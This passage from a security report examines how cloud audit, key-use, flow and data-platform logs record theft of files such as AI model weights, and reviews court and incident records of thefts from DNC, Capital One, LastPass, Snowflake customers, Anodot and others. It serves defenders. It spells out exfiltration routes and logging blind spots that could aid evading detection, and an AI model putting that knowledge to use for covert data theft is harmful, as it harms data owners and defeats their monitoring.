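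No log could fully resolve part of this complaint, because programs normally read stored files by downloading them. Mitiga presents AWS as a provider that gives each type of access its own event name, but its AWS examples group a metadata view, a download and several reads under "GetObject". The complaint about copies is much stronger, because the provider carries out a server-side copy itself and so knows the file's destination, which is what a defender most needs to know. AWS has a separate operation for such copies.

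Google told Mitiga that its logs could be better for this kind of investigation but that it did not consider the problem a vulnerability. The countermeasures that came out of the exchange include VPC Service Controls, which can block the copy, and a header that a proxy in the customer's network adds to outgoing requests to limit them to approved organisations. The header can't stop a thief who uses a stolen credential elsewhere, because those requests never pass through the proxy. Customers without either control can search for reads at unusual times, from unusual identities or addresses, or in unusual numbers.

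Google did not promise in its reply to separate the events, and it is unclear whether it has done so since 2023. A customer can check by viewing a harmless file's metadata, downloading the file, copying it to a bucket in another organisation, and comparing the log entries. If the entries look alike, the customer can't treat the number of read events as the number of stolen files.

### Key-use logs

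AWS also logs every successful operation of its key service by default, including each decryption request. These are management events, so they appear in CloudTrail's free 90-day history, with the usual delays.

Key-use logs can partly make up for missing object logs. If the weights are encrypted with a key in AWS's key management service, reading them leaves a log entry with the identity that used the key, even if the customer never turned on data events. S3's basic encryption, the default for new files since January 2023, leaves no such entry because S3 manages those keys itself.

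Logged decryptions also do not always match downloads one to one. Many customers save money by using S3 Bucket Keys, an option that lets S3 reuse key material for a short time. A thief might then download many files while the log shows only a few decryptions, and those entries name the bucket instead of the individual file. They may also list the address of an AWS service as the source instead of the thief's.

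When an outside account uses a customer's key, AWS logs the operation in both accounts. The key-use log should therefore give the owner of a shared encrypted snapshot a second record of any unknown account that uses the owner's key to copy it. If the key service refuses the outside account, AWS logs the refusal only in that account, so the owner gets no warning of failed attempts.

Because the key service generates so many events, AWS lets customers exclude them from a trail. They must exclude all key events or none, and they can't recover the excluded events from the trail later. CloudTrail records the change to the trail's settings as a PutEventSelectors event. An investigator who finds no key events should look for that event before concluding that nobody used the keys.

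Since April 2026, AWS's key service has offered a simpler check by displaying the time and type of each key's last cryptographic operation, with the identifier of the matching CloudTrail event (AWS, 2026). This helps little with a key that production servers use every minute, because the next legitimate use replaces the information. But if the key to an archived model that has supposedly not been loaded in months was used yesterday, that is a good reason to check the log.

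### Flow logs and a platform's histories

Flow logs are the only records here that measure network traffic, and they cover only the customer's own virtual network. Flow logging is off until the customer turns it on. By default, AWS groups traffic into windows of up to ten minutes, which the customer can shorten to one minute, and it usually delivers the entries five to ten minutes after a window ends. The customer pays by log volume and chooses how long to keep the logs. Entries never identify the receiving account, so if a server uploads weights to a thief's bucket, the customer needs the object log to find out which bucket it was.

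The customer's cloud audit log doesn't cover queries on a data platform, so the platform keeps its own records. Snowflake's login history lists each sign-in attempt with the user, source address and authentication method. Its query history contains the text of each query, the user who ran it and the amount of data involved. Both are on by default and go back one year. Snowflake doesn't charge extra to record them, but customers pay for the computing time to search them. New entries can take up to two hours to appear in the login history and up to 45 minutes in the query history.

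A query that exports data to outside storage includes either the location or the name of a destination that someone defined earlier. If it has only the name, an investigator may need to find the query that defined the destination to learn where the data went, and even then may have only a bucket's name. If a thief shares data directly with another Snowflake account, the command includes that account's name, much as AWS's snapshot entry does. If the thief downloads results to a laptop, the login address is the main clue. Other connected services keep their own logs, and how detailed those logs are often depends on the customer's subscription.

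### MITRE's list of events to watch

MITRE publishes "detection strategies", which match the techniques in its catalogue to log events. The one for transfers to an outside cloud account is DET0573, which MITRE ATT&CK first issued in October 2025 and last changed in May 2026. It has three parts, called analytics:

| Analytic | What it is meant to detect | Events listed |
|---|---|---|
| AN1580 | Transfers and sharing between accounts at one cloud provider | In CloudTrail: CreateSnapshot, CopySnapshot, ModifySnapshotAttribute and PutBucketPolicy. In AWS flow logs: large transfers between internal addresses or between accounts |
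| AN1581 | Sharing of files with outsiders from Microsoft's office services | SharingSet, AnonymousLinkCreated and FileAccessed |
| AN1582 | Sharing or transfer of ownership in other online services | In Google Drive: `drive.permission.add`. In Box: `collaboration.invite` |

Each analytic also has settings for the defender to fill in. AN1580 needs a list of approved outside accounts, the regions to watch, a minimum size for snapshots or files, and the maximum time between creating a snapshot and sharing it. The list of accounts is the most useful setting because the sharing event contains the recipient's account number. The time limit is riskier because it would exclude a snapshot shared long after it was created. The size limit requires a separate lookup because the sharing event doesn't include the size.

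The four CloudTrail events in AN1580 are management events, so any AWS customer can watch for them without paying for data events. But relying only on management events means that AN1580 has no event for a file download or a server-side copy with a stolen identity. It also omits changes to replication settings and the sharing of machine images, although CloudTrail records both by default. Its description mentions Azure and shared access signatures, but all four events come from AWS.

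In the victim's log, CopySnapshot records a copy made by an identity in the victim's account, for instance to encrypt the data with a key that the thief can share. If the recipient of a shared snapshot copies it, the victim's log records SharedSnapshotCopyInitiated, an event that MITRE doesn't list. Defenders should also monitor that event and SharedSnapshotVolumeCreated.

The flow-log entry is the weakest item because it doesn't help with shared snapshots or copies between buckets. MITRE's advice to filter traffic between virtual networks has the same limitation. File downloads, the simplest path, come under T1530, so a company that used DET0573 alone would not cover them.

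### The four paths against the logs

In the table, the cloud account is on AWS and the platform is Snowflake. "Optional" marks a log that the customer has to turn on before the theft.

| Path | Control-plane log | Object log (optional) | Key-use log | Flow log (optional) | Platform histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared snapshot or image | Records the sharing, with the recipient's account number. For snapshots, also records when the recipient starts a copy or builds a disk | No entry for the sharing. The owner gets no entries for block reads by another account | Records the recipient's successful use of the owner's key, if the snapshot is encrypted | At most a brief request to the provider | No entry |
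| Server-side copy or replication | Records changes to bucket rules or replication settings. No entry for a copy that needs no such change | Records the copy request, with the destination bucket's name | Records decryption if the files use the key service, though not always once per file | At most a brief request to the provider | No entry |
| Direct download or signed link | No entry for the download | Records the file, the identity and the source address | Records decryption if the files use the key service, though not always once per file | Records the traffic only if the thief uses a machine in the customer's network | No entry |
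| Export through a platform or integration | No entry for data held on the platform | Records reads from the customer's own buckets by a connected service | Records decryption of files in those buckets if they use the key service | No entry for the platform's own transfer | Record the login address and the export query, which may name the destination |

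## Court and incident records: thefts from cloud accounts

Good logs don't guarantee that anyone will notice a theft. Public documentation of five cases from 2016 to 2025 is detailed enough to trace events from the break-in towards the discovery. Four of the victims lost data from AWS and one from Azure.

### The Democratic National Committee, 2016

In September 2016, officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, stole snapshots from a cloud account of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of twelve officers, *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), states that they got into DNC machines at a cloud provider but does not explain how.

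In its lawsuit against Russia and others, the Democratic National Committee (2018) says the provider was AWS and describes the account's protections. Staff had to sign in to a private network with a password and a six-digit code from their phones. The servers accepted connections only from certain addresses, and the DNC monitored sign-in attempts. As the plaintiff, the DNC had reason to present its security in a good light, but if this description is right, a stolen password alone would not have been enough to get in.

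Once inside, the officers used the provider's own backup feature to create snapshots, then moved them to accounts they had opened with the same provider. They took about 300 GB, roughly the size of the smallest two-bit version of Mistral Large 4. The machines held test versions of the DNC's analytics software and database queries, which it used to study voters. Companies may guard test servers less closely than production servers, but a snapshot of a test server can contain equally valuable software.

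The security firm CrowdStrike, which the DNC had hired after an earlier break-in that spring, discovered the unauthorised users on September 20. The complaint doesn't identify the event that revealed them. Forensic analysis later showed that the officers had moved the snapshots to other AWS accounts. The complaint doesn't identify the log that supported this finding either, but CloudTrail's snapshot-sharing event would contain the recipient's account number.

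According to the complaint, the officers stole snapshots between September 5 and September 22. CrowdStrike, the DNC's security firm, discovered the intruders on September 20, which by the complaint's dates was 15 days after the first theft and two days before the last. Accounts differ on when the copying began, and if it began only on September 20, CrowdStrike noticed it the same day. In either case, the thefts apparently continued after the discovery.

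The same GRU operation had also targeted computers on the DNC's own network. In April, officers compressed gigabytes of files on those computers and later sent them through an encrypted connection to a rented computer in Illinois. Because that transfer left the DNC's network, egress monitoring could have detected it.

In June, the GRU put malicious software on a DNC backup server. The DNC didn't find it until October, more than four months later. It believes that no data left the server, because a firewall rule added a few hours after the software arrived had blocked contact with outside computers. A rule like that could not have stopped the September thefts, because the snapshots moved between accounts inside AWS.

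The indictment came almost two years after the snapshot theft. The officers have not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence against them.

### Capital One, 2019

Capital One, a large American bank, stored credit card applications in AWS buckets. In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a software engineer who had worked for AWS, copied data on about 106 million people from those buckets. The evidence is stronger than in the DNC case because a jury heard it and convicted her.

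The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes how Thompson built scanners to search AWS customers' servers for misconfigured web application firewalls, which filter requests to a website. The misconfiguration allowed commands sent from outside to run on a server. Thompson used such commands to obtain credentials for a role, an identity that a program or user can take on temporarily. The credentials probably came from the instance metadata address, which flow logs don't cover.

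The role at Capital One appears from its name to have belonged to the firewall, but it had permission to read customer data. *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, by FBI agent Martini (2019), describes one command that listed more than 700 buckets and another that copied the contents of those the role could read. The files ended up on a server at Thompson's home in Seattle.

The thief downloaded the files directly, using a stolen credential. The logged copy commands came from the address of a commercial service that hides its customers' addresses, so the files would have bypassed the bank's gateway.

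Encryption didn't stop the theft either. Capital One said that it encrypts its data as standard, but that "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data". The bank had also tokenized many Social Security numbers, replacing them with stand-in values that were useless to a thief with the role's permissions. Cybersecurity Dive reports that about 140,000 credit card customers had their Social Security numbers exposed, a small fraction of those affected.

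Capital One's logs contained several clues:

| Date in 2019 | Entry in Capital One's logs |
|---|---|
| March 12 | An attempt to reach the bank's data from an address belonging to the commercial service |
| March 22 | The firewall's role lists the buckets several times, from addresses that the FBI agent attributed to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations |
| March 22 | The role copies files, including one that it read at no other time between January 1 and July 20 |
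| April 21 | Someone lists the buckets again from another of the service's addresses |

According to the bank, the role did not normally list buckets. An alert for bucket listing, or for use of the role from an unfamiliar network, could have exposed Thompson on March 22. The bank could also search more than six months of individual file reads, so it had evidently turned on some form of object logging. It had the right records, but nobody acted on them for almost four months.

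On July 17, a stranger warned Capital One by emailing its address for reporting security flaws and pointing to a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The file contained the commands and the list of buckets, and its web address included Thompson's full name. Capital One tested the commands, found that they worked, and matched the file's timestamp to an entry in its logs.

Capital One says the data was stolen on March 22 and 23 and that it discovered the theft on July 19. The email arrived 117 days after the first copying, and the bank confirmed the theft two days later. It then contacted the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Paige Thompson*.

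Thompson had stolen data from more than 30 organisations, including a state agency, a foreign telecommunications group and a company that sells protection against data theft. She also used some victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency until at least August 5, a week after the FBI filed its complaint. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker indicted on federal charges for wire fraud* (2019) reports that law enforcement had identified many of the victims and was working to notify them, so some may well have first learned of the theft from law enforcement.

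The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), imposed an $80 million penalty because the bank had not set up effective risk assessment before moving major operations to the cloud and had not corrected the deficiencies in time (OCC 2020). In its *Consent Order* (2020), the OCC also found that the bank lacked adequate data loss prevention controls and did not deal effectively with alerts. Internal auditors had missed many weaknesses, and the board had not held managers to account for some of the problems the auditors did report.

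The finding on alerts may mean that the bank's systems had flagged Thompson and that staff didn't act on the warning. But the order doesn't link the finding to any particular alert, and the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The OCC also required the bank to develop ways to "prevent and detect unauthorized disclosure of sensitive information" sent outside its systems. To catch another theft like Thompson's, those controls would have to cover requests to the storage service as well as traffic at the gateway.

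The OCC ended the order in August 2022. By then, the bank had agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action, though it and AWS both denied liability.

A jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and several computer crimes in June 2022. Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to time served and probation, and prosecutors appealed. *Ninth Circuit reverses probation sentence for Paige Thompson* (2025) reports that an appeals court threw out the sentence in March 2025. The federal guidelines had recommended 168 to 210 months in prison. Lasnik again chose time served at the resentencing, with five years of supervised release, three of them in home confinement. He also kept the order for her to pay $40.7 million in restitution, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*.

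### LastPass, 2022

LastPass sells a password manager, which keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted "vault". The company stored backups of the vaults in AWS buckets. It published its own account of the theft in early 2023.

In August 2022 an intruder took over a LastPass software engineer's laptop and stole source code and technical information. LastPass ended that intrusion within days, but the intruder used what they had learned to target one of the four engineers with access to the keys for the company's backups. They broke into this engineer's home computer through a flaw in a media program and recorded the engineer's master password. They used it to open the engineer's company vault, which contained the access keys and decryption keys for the backups.

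The intruder then copied backups directly from storage. With the stolen decryption keys, the intruder could remove LastPass's own encryption from the backups, but customers' passwords had a second layer of encryption that depended on each customer's master password, which LastPass did not hold. A thief with a copy can still try to guess weak master passwords indefinitely.

LastPass had logging and alerts turned on throughout. It reported that these did not immediately reveal the theft because the intruder was using a senior engineer's valid credentials in storage that staff also used for legitimate work. AWS's GuardDuty eventually alerted LastPass when the intruder tried to use cloud roles for unauthorised activity. An intruder who had only read the backups might have avoided that alert.

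The company says the intruder was active around its cloud storage for 75 days, from August 12 to October 26. It told customers in December that the intruder had copied vault backups. Britain's data protection regulator fined the company's UK business about £1.2 million three years later.

### Two intrusions that ended in destruction, 2025

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a group that steals data and demands ransoms. MITRE lists the group as an example of attackers transferring data to an outside cloud account. In August 2025, Microsoft described one of the group's attacks, on a large company with several subsidiaries and several Azure tenancies.

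The group first gained control of parts of the company's internal network. There it found an account with the highest administrator rights in the cloud and no second login factor. It reset that account's password on the internal network, and the company's synchronisation system passed the new password to the cloud.

The intruders used administrator access to give themselves control of the company's Azure resources, expose storage accounts to the internet and obtain the accounts' access keys. They then used AzCopy, Microsoft's own copying tool, to send data to systems they controlled. Azure's activity log records permission changes and requests for storage keys by default, but not reads of stored files. Microsoft noted that the company had deployed its security software unevenly, which left parts of its systems poorly monitored.

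After copying the data, the group deleted files and backups in bulk and sent a ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from an employee's account. Microsoft did not say how long the copying had gone unnoticed, but the deletions and ransom demand would almost certainly have alerted the victim company to the attack.

Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* describes a much faster intrusion at an unnamed company. In August 2025, attackers put credential-stealing code into nx, a popular set of tools for building software. An employee's code editor loaded an update, and the malicious code stole the employee's GitHub token.

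A group that Google calls UNC6426 used the token to obtain credentials for a GitHub service account. The company had set up its AWS account to trust automated jobs from GitHub, and the role for those jobs could create other roles. The group used that role to create another with full administrator rights, less than 72 hours after the first theft of credentials.

The group used that role to take files from S3 buckets, delete production servers and databases, and make the company's private code repositories public. CloudTrail records the creation of a role by default, so an immediate alert for new administrators could have caught the group before it used the role. A weekly review would probably have come too late. A complete object log would mainly have helped the company work out afterwards which files the group had taken.

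### How the victims found out

| Theft | Path | Time | What exposed it, or would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNC, 2016 | Snapshots moved to outside accounts | Discovered within 15 days at most, by the DNC's dates | A security firm's monitoring |
| Capital One, 2019 | Direct download | 117 days to the tip | An email from a stranger |
| LastPass, 2022 | Direct download | Intruder active for 75 days | A GuardDuty alert about misuse of roles |
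| Storm-0501, 2025 | Copying to the group's own systems | Not published | Mass deletion and a ransom demand |
| UNC6426, 2025 | Direct download | Administrator rights in under 72 hours | Deleted servers and public code repositories |

In none of the five cases is a rise in outgoing traffic at the victim's gateway reported to have revealed the theft. That is consistent with how the data moved, but five cases are too few to show that monitoring the gateway never helps. In the DNC and LastPass cases, monitoring software or a monitoring service raised an alert. At LastPass, the intruder set it off by attempting something other than the copying, and the DNC's complaint does not make clear what set it off there. The copying itself is therefore not known to have triggered an alert in any of the five cases.

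The other three thieves revealed their own thefts. Thompson posted her commands under her own name, and the two groups in 2025 destroyed systems that their victims were using. A thief who wanted to run a stolen AI model privately would have no reason to do either. The GRU officers and the LastPass intruder are better examples of how such a thief would behave, because they tried to stay hidden and their victims had to find them.

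The records were much more useful after the first warning than before it. Capital One took two days to confirm a theft it had missed for months. The DNC's investigators could tell that the snapshots had gone to outside accounts, even though the officers had earlier cleared event logs on a DNC computer. An intruder can often delete the logs on a company's own machine but has a harder time reaching the cloud provider's records.

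### Thefts missing from the record

A theft that nobody notices produces no indictment or incident report, so these cases can't show how often thefts from cloud accounts happen, and they can give a misleading picture of how thieves behave.

Suppose there are 200 thefts, half by thieves who demand a ransom or boast and half by thieves who stay quiet. If victims discover 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second, then 90 per cent of the known cases involve a thief who revealed the theft. Someone who read only the known cases might conclude that thieves usually reveal their thefts, although only half did.

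The same bias affects published delays between theft and discovery. They leave out thefts that nobody has discovered, so the average delay among known thefts is probably shorter than the average among all thefts. Capital One learned of its theft after 117 days only because someone sent an email. Without that email, the delay would have kept growing and would not appear in any statistics.

Thompson's other victims offer a partial way around this problem. Investigators could trace them without waiting for more than 30 organisations to report a loss, because Thompson had kept the stolen data at home and posted lists of files online. The number of victims who already knew about the theft isn't public, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from the case. These thefts also came to light only because Thompson was careless.

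Companies also don't disclose every theft they find. Data breach laws mostly concern personal information, so a company usually has to report the theft of customer records but may not have to report a theft of only model weights, and it has commercial reasons not to. A lack of public reports of stolen weights would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

Case reports also rarely include the number of false alarms. LastPass's report shows that GuardDuty can expose an intruder who has valid credentials, but it omits how many harmless alerts staff had to check in the same months. A defender needs that number to judge whether staff would notice a real alert among the false ones.

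## Court and incident records: thefts through data platforms and integrations

A theft from a cloud account leaves evidence with two companies, the customer and the cloud provider. A theft through a data platform or integration can leave evidence with a third. Suppose a company keeps its sales records on Snowflake and lets an analytics firm read them with an integration token. A thief could break into the analytics firm and use its token to copy the records from Snowflake without touching the company's own systems. Because one platform or integrator serves many customers, a single campaign can reach a hundred organisations or more.

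### Snowflake customers, 2024

In 2024, a group of thieves signed in to many companies' Snowflake accounts with stolen passwords, took their data and demanded money. Mandiant (2024), the Google-owned security firm that investigated, traced every incident it worked on to stolen customer credentials and found no evidence that the thefts began with a breach of Snowflake's own systems.

The passwords came from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers. Mandiant found that some dated from November 2020 and still worked years later, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. At least 79.7 per cent of the accounts the group used had a record of earlier credential exposure. In principle, the owners could have found most of these accounts by searching collections of leaked passwords, and changed the passwords before the thefts.

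Two other controls could have made the passwords much less useful. The accounts did not use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. They also had no network allow list, a setting that accepts sign-ins only from chosen addresses. CyberMaterial's profile *UNC5537*, which summarises Mandiant's research, reports that the thieves, whom Mandiant calls UNC5537, mostly connected through commercial services that hide their users' addresses. A list limited to a company's own addresses would have blocked those connections.

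Once signed in, the thieves used Snowflake's ordinary export functions. They listed the tables, copied the ones they wanted into a temporary storage area inside Snowflake, compressed the copies and downloaded them to rented servers. The data therefore never passed through the victims' network gateways. Snowflake deletes that temporary area when the user's session ends, but the query history still contains the commands that created and filled it.

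The victims had good evidence in the login, session and query records of their own Snowflake accounts, and Mandiant's guide to searching for the thieves describes several patterns to look for there. The thieves often checked what the stolen identity had permission to read before they took a table. The number of different tables it opened then jumped well above its normal level. The session records also include the name of the program that connected, which was a useful clue because the thieves sometimes used their own tool.

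Mandiant suggests comparing each account with its own average, because heavy use by an automated program can hide unusual activity in one person's account. Suppose an analyst normally opens 5 tables a day and an automated program opens 2,000. If a thief uses the analyst's password to open 60, the company's total rises by less than 3 per cent, but the analyst's figure is 12 times its usual level. Mandiant found these patterns in accounts it investigated after a theft, so they don't show how many honest users would look just as suspicious.

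Mandiant discovered the Snowflake extortion campaign through the stolen data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Canadian Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Snowflake Extortion Campaign* (2026) reports that Mandiant analysed a set of database records in April 2024 and later determined that they came from a victim's Snowflake account. After finding signs of a wider campaign, Mandiant told Snowflake on May 22, according to teiss, another security news site. The two companies then warned customers who might have lost data.

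Estimates of the delay depend on when the thefts began. teiss dates the first attacks to mid-April, about five weeks before Mandiant contacted Snowflake. US prosecutors put the start in February, which makes the delay 12 to 16 weeks. They also say the thefts continued until October 2024, four months after Mandiant publicly described the campaign.

### The number of victims and the prosecutions

Sources use the figure most often given for the campaign, 165 organisations, to mean different things. In June 2024, Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reported it as the number of Snowflake customers warned that they were potentially exposed. In August 2026, the US Justice Department used it for customers whose data the group had stolen. The Hacker News notes that the department's announcement gives "over 165" in one place and "over 150" in another.

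A list of customers to warn would normally include some who lost nothing, so the two totals were unlikely to match exactly. Investigators may have ruled out some customers on the first list and found others who weren't on it. Probably around 150 or 165 organisations lost data, but the sources don't support a more exact count.

The department also says that the thefts exposed records of at least 100 million people. Nearly all of them may be customers of one victim, the American telephone company AT&T. Krebs (2026), in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*, reports that one of the thieves admitted taking call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. AT&T confirmed in July 2024 that the records covered nearly all its mobile customers for six months of 2022. The records showed who had contacted whom but not the content of the calls or texts. Other victims lost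 payroll records, passport numbers and Social Security numbers.

The thief who made that admission, Connor Riley Moucka of Kitchener, Ontario, pleaded guilty in Seattle on August 5, 2026, to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy. According to the Justice Department, the group collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms, and the victim companies lost over $9.5 million, not counting their own customers' losses. Moucka personally made at least $495,000.

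The court scheduled Moucka's sentencing for October 27, 2026, and Help Net Security's *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts* (2026) still gave that date in late September. The identity theft charge carries a mandatory minimum of two years in prison, and the other charges carry a maximum of 30 years.

Krebs (2026), in *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions*, reports that a court in Seattle sentenced the soldier, Cameron Wagenius, on September 25 and ordered him to pay $294,978 in restitution. Wagenius had pleaded guilty in a related case about the extortion of telephone companies. John Erin Binns, whom prosecutors charged alongside Moucka, was still outside US custody in August 2026.

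### The dispute over responsibility

Snowflake says its platform was not breached, and Mandiant's findings support this. Mandiant worked with Snowflake on the investigation, so its findings aren't fully independent, but prosecutors also say the thefts began with stolen customer logins. Cloud Security Alliance's *Breach Debrief* describes the usual "shared responsibility" model, in which the platform keeps its software secure while customers manage their own settings and decide who can sign in. By that standard, the victims were at fault for leaving old passwords in use without MFA.

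The case against Snowflake is that it made MFA optional. Customers could protect millions of people's records with a password alone, and many did. Snowflake could have required MFA for every customer, but under shared responsibility each customer had to enforce it separately. Snowflake was also better placed to see the whole campaign. CyberMaterial reports that the thieves ran similar commands in many customers' accounts, and Snowflake could have compared those commands across accounts, while each customer could see only its own.

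The two sides are partly answering different questions. Mandiant has strong evidence of how the thieves got in, but it doesn't settle whether a platform that holds this much sensitive data should accept a password alone. Snowflake later decided to stop doing so, which shows that a stricter rule was practical but isn't an admission of fault.

Snowflake's move to mandatory MFA has taken more than two years. The company first tightened its password rules and announced the coming requirement. Since October 2024 it has required MFA by default for people who use newly created accounts. The final phase, which ends password-only sign-in for all remaining human users and programs, was due to run account by account from August to October 2026, according to Snowflake documentation that The Hacker News checked on August 6. Trial accounts are exempt, as are reader accounts, which let outsiders query data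 that a customer shares with them. Krebs's statement in September 2026 that Snowflake has mandated MFA on all accounts is therefore too broad.

Claims of thefts from Snowflake accounts have continued. Waqas (2026), in *ASOS Hackers Hijack App Notifications, Claim Snowflake Data Breach*, reports that in October 2026 hackers took over the app notifications of ASOS, an online clothes shop, and claimed to have compromised its Snowflake account. ASOS said someone may have accessed customers' details. The claim about Snowflake comes only from the hackers, so it is weak evidence of a gap in the new rules.

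MFA also does little to protect accounts that programs use. An analytics service that reads a customer's tables every night can't enter a code from a phone, so it usually signs in with a key or token. In the next three campaigns, thieves either stole such tokens or set up their own automated connections.

### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift, an AI chat service for companies' websites made by the sales-software company Salesloft, held tokens that gave it access to customers' data in Salesforce, a platform for sales and support records. According to Akamai, a security and web-services company, thieves broke into Salesloft's platform in early to mid-August 2025, stole these tokens and used them to take business contact details and the text of some support cases from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts.

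Cory Michal, head of security at AppOmni, which sells protection for online services, told SecurityBrief Asia that the thieves had targeted hundreds of Salesforce customers and exported data methodically. He thought this discipline suggested that a government was behind the thefts. Later, in IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), he described a possible overlap with ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group. It is therefore still uncertain who carried out the thefts.

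Salesloft announced in August that it had found a security problem in Drift. Salesforce cancelled the stolen tokens, which closed the route into its platform. But Michal explained that the thieves had searched the Salesforce data for other credentials, such as keys to other services, and that each stayed valid until the customer replaced it. In January 2026, about five months after the token thefts, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and an extortion demand. IT Brew cites reporting that the attackers had used data from the Drift thefts.

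This second stage matters more to an AI developer than the loss of sales contacts. A chat service has no reason to have access to model weights, but if an engineer pasted a cloud access key into a support case, a thief who read the case could use the key to download weights directly from their storage bucket. The download would look like any other made with a stolen credential, and the cloud account's logs wouldn't show where the thief had found the key.

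### UNC3944's transfers to cloud storage

UNC3944, better known as Scattered Spider, set up new connections rather than taking over one that its victims had approved, as the thieves in the Drift case did. Its members phoned companies' help desks and persuaded staff to help them get into employees' accounts. Dark Reading's *Scattered Spider Pivots to SaaS Application Attacks* reports Mandiant's finding that the group then used Airbyte, Fivetran and similar tools to copy data from victims' online applications to Amazon S3 buckets. Techzine adds that the group controlled the receiving storage, some of which was on Google Cloud.

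These are legitimate tools that copy data between services on a schedule, often to load it into a data platform. Mandiant noted that they needed only credentials and a path to the data, and often cost little or nothing. The same approach would work on a Snowflake account.

If the tool runs on its maker's servers, the data moves from one online service to another without passing through the victim's network. The application's log might show the stolen identity and the tool's address, but the name of the destination bucket is in the tool's settings, which belong to the thief's account. A company that has never used Fivetran can treat any connection from it as suspicious, but one that uses it every day would need to check which identity approved each connection and whether the tool had started reading anything new.

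### Anodot, 2026

Anodot sells software that monitors companies' business data for anomalies, such as a sudden drop in sales. The software needs tokens that can read customers' data. In April 2026, thieves used tokens stolen from Anodot to enter the accounts of more than a dozen of its customers, mainly on Snowflake. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility. It also claimed to have stolen data from dozens of companies and to have had access to Anodot for some time, but it had an interest in exaggerating.

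*Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS* (Cardiet, 2026) dates the first public sign of trouble to April 4, when Anodot reported outages in its connections to Snowflake, Amazon S3 and Kinesis, an AWS service for streaming data. News of the thefts broke three days later. RH-ISAC, an information-sharing group for retailers and hospitality companies, reported in its alert *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* (2026) that Snowflake had confirmed "unusual activity" affecting a small number of customers and linked it to an outside integration. Snowflake locked the accounts that might be affected and notified their owners. TechRadar also reports that more than a dozen customers lost data.

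Two years earlier, Snowflake learned of the thefts from Mandiant. This time, Snowflake appears to have detected at least some of the activity itself, but too late to stop the thieves from taking data. "Unusual activity" could mean a strange address, a large export or an odd query, so it is unclear from the phrase which record led to the detection.

Vimeo, a video hosting company, was one of the victims. *Video site Vimeo blames security incident on Anodot breach* (The Record, 2026) reports that Vimeo said the thieves had accessed technical data, video titles and some customers' email addresses. The company disabled all of Anodot's credentials and removed the integration after learning of the incident. *The Vimeo data breach exposed personal information of 119,000 people* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that ShinyHunters later published 106 GB of stolen files. According to *ShinyHunters exploit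 Anodot incident to target Vimeo* (Paganini, 2026), the group also claimed to have taken data from Vimeo's account on BigQuery, Google's data platform, and more than 78.6 million records from the game studio Rockstar Games.

National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #491* (2026) calls Anodot a "former technology provider" to Inditex, Zara's parent company, yet the incident exposed 197,000 email addresses of Zara customers. Either Anodot still had a working token or it had kept some of the data. Inditex could have cancelled a leftover token when the contract ended, but only Anodot could delete data on its own systems.

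### The blocked attempt on Salesforce

The Anodot thieves also tried to use stolen tokens to take data from Salesforce. RH-ISAC reports that the attempt was detected before it succeeded. The only explanation of how comes from ShinyHunters, which said that "AI detection" had blocked it but didn't identify the product, who ran it or what it noticed. ShinyHunters may have meant a Salesforce system or a victim's own software, or the thieves may have been guessing after their tokens stopped working. The episode therefore doesn't establish that AI-based detection works.

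Such attempts on Salesforce were still succeeding in June 2026, when thieves used stolen tokens from Klue, a service that helps companies track their competitors, to copy customers' Salesforce data. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) reports nearly 1,000 data requests in 15 minutes, or about one a second, and copying that lasted more than six hours in some cases. Klue detected suspicious activity on June 12 and disabled the tokens. The victims included Huntress, Tanium and Recorded Future, security companies whose expertise did not prevent the loss.

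One request a second might be normal for an integration that updates thousands of records. It would stand out only to someone who knew how often that integration usually made requests. Cardiet, who works for the security company Vectra AI, argues for comparing activity with its usual pattern in this way, because each system receives a valid login or a permitted query and would not flag it. Vectra sells software that makes such comparisons, so it benefits if customers agree, but the Klue and Anodot thefts fit the argument.

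Cardiet is less convincing on what customers can do for themselves. She writes that only the vendor can replace a stolen service token and that network allow lists no longer cover this route. A customer may not be able to issue Anodot a new token, but Vimeo disabled the old ones. An allow list could help if the customer accepted Anodot's identity only from Anodot's own addresses and the thieves used the tokens from somewhere else. It would fail if they worked from inside Anodot's systems, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether they did.

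Her point about tokens that outlive a password change is better supported. During the 2024 thefts, one attacker boasted of still being able to run commands with a "master token" in accounts that victims had already secured. A company that responds to a theft by changing passwords therefore also has to end open sessions and cancel tokens.

Anodot also connects to Amazon S3, so this kind of theft could reach model weights stored there. RH-ISAC says the thieves tried the stolen tokens on numerous cloud storage and software services, not just Snowflake. None of the known victims reported losing weights, but a developer would be at risk if the token it gave Anodot could read its whole S3 account when the service needed only one bucket of usage statistics.

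### Which company held which logs

Mandiant's guide documents the Snowflake records that customers could search in 2024. The other entries in this table are inferences from how the services work, so they show where evidence would be rather than what investigators found.

| Theft | Victim | Platform | Integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, 2024 | Its own login, session and query histories for the past year | The same activity across all customers | None involved |
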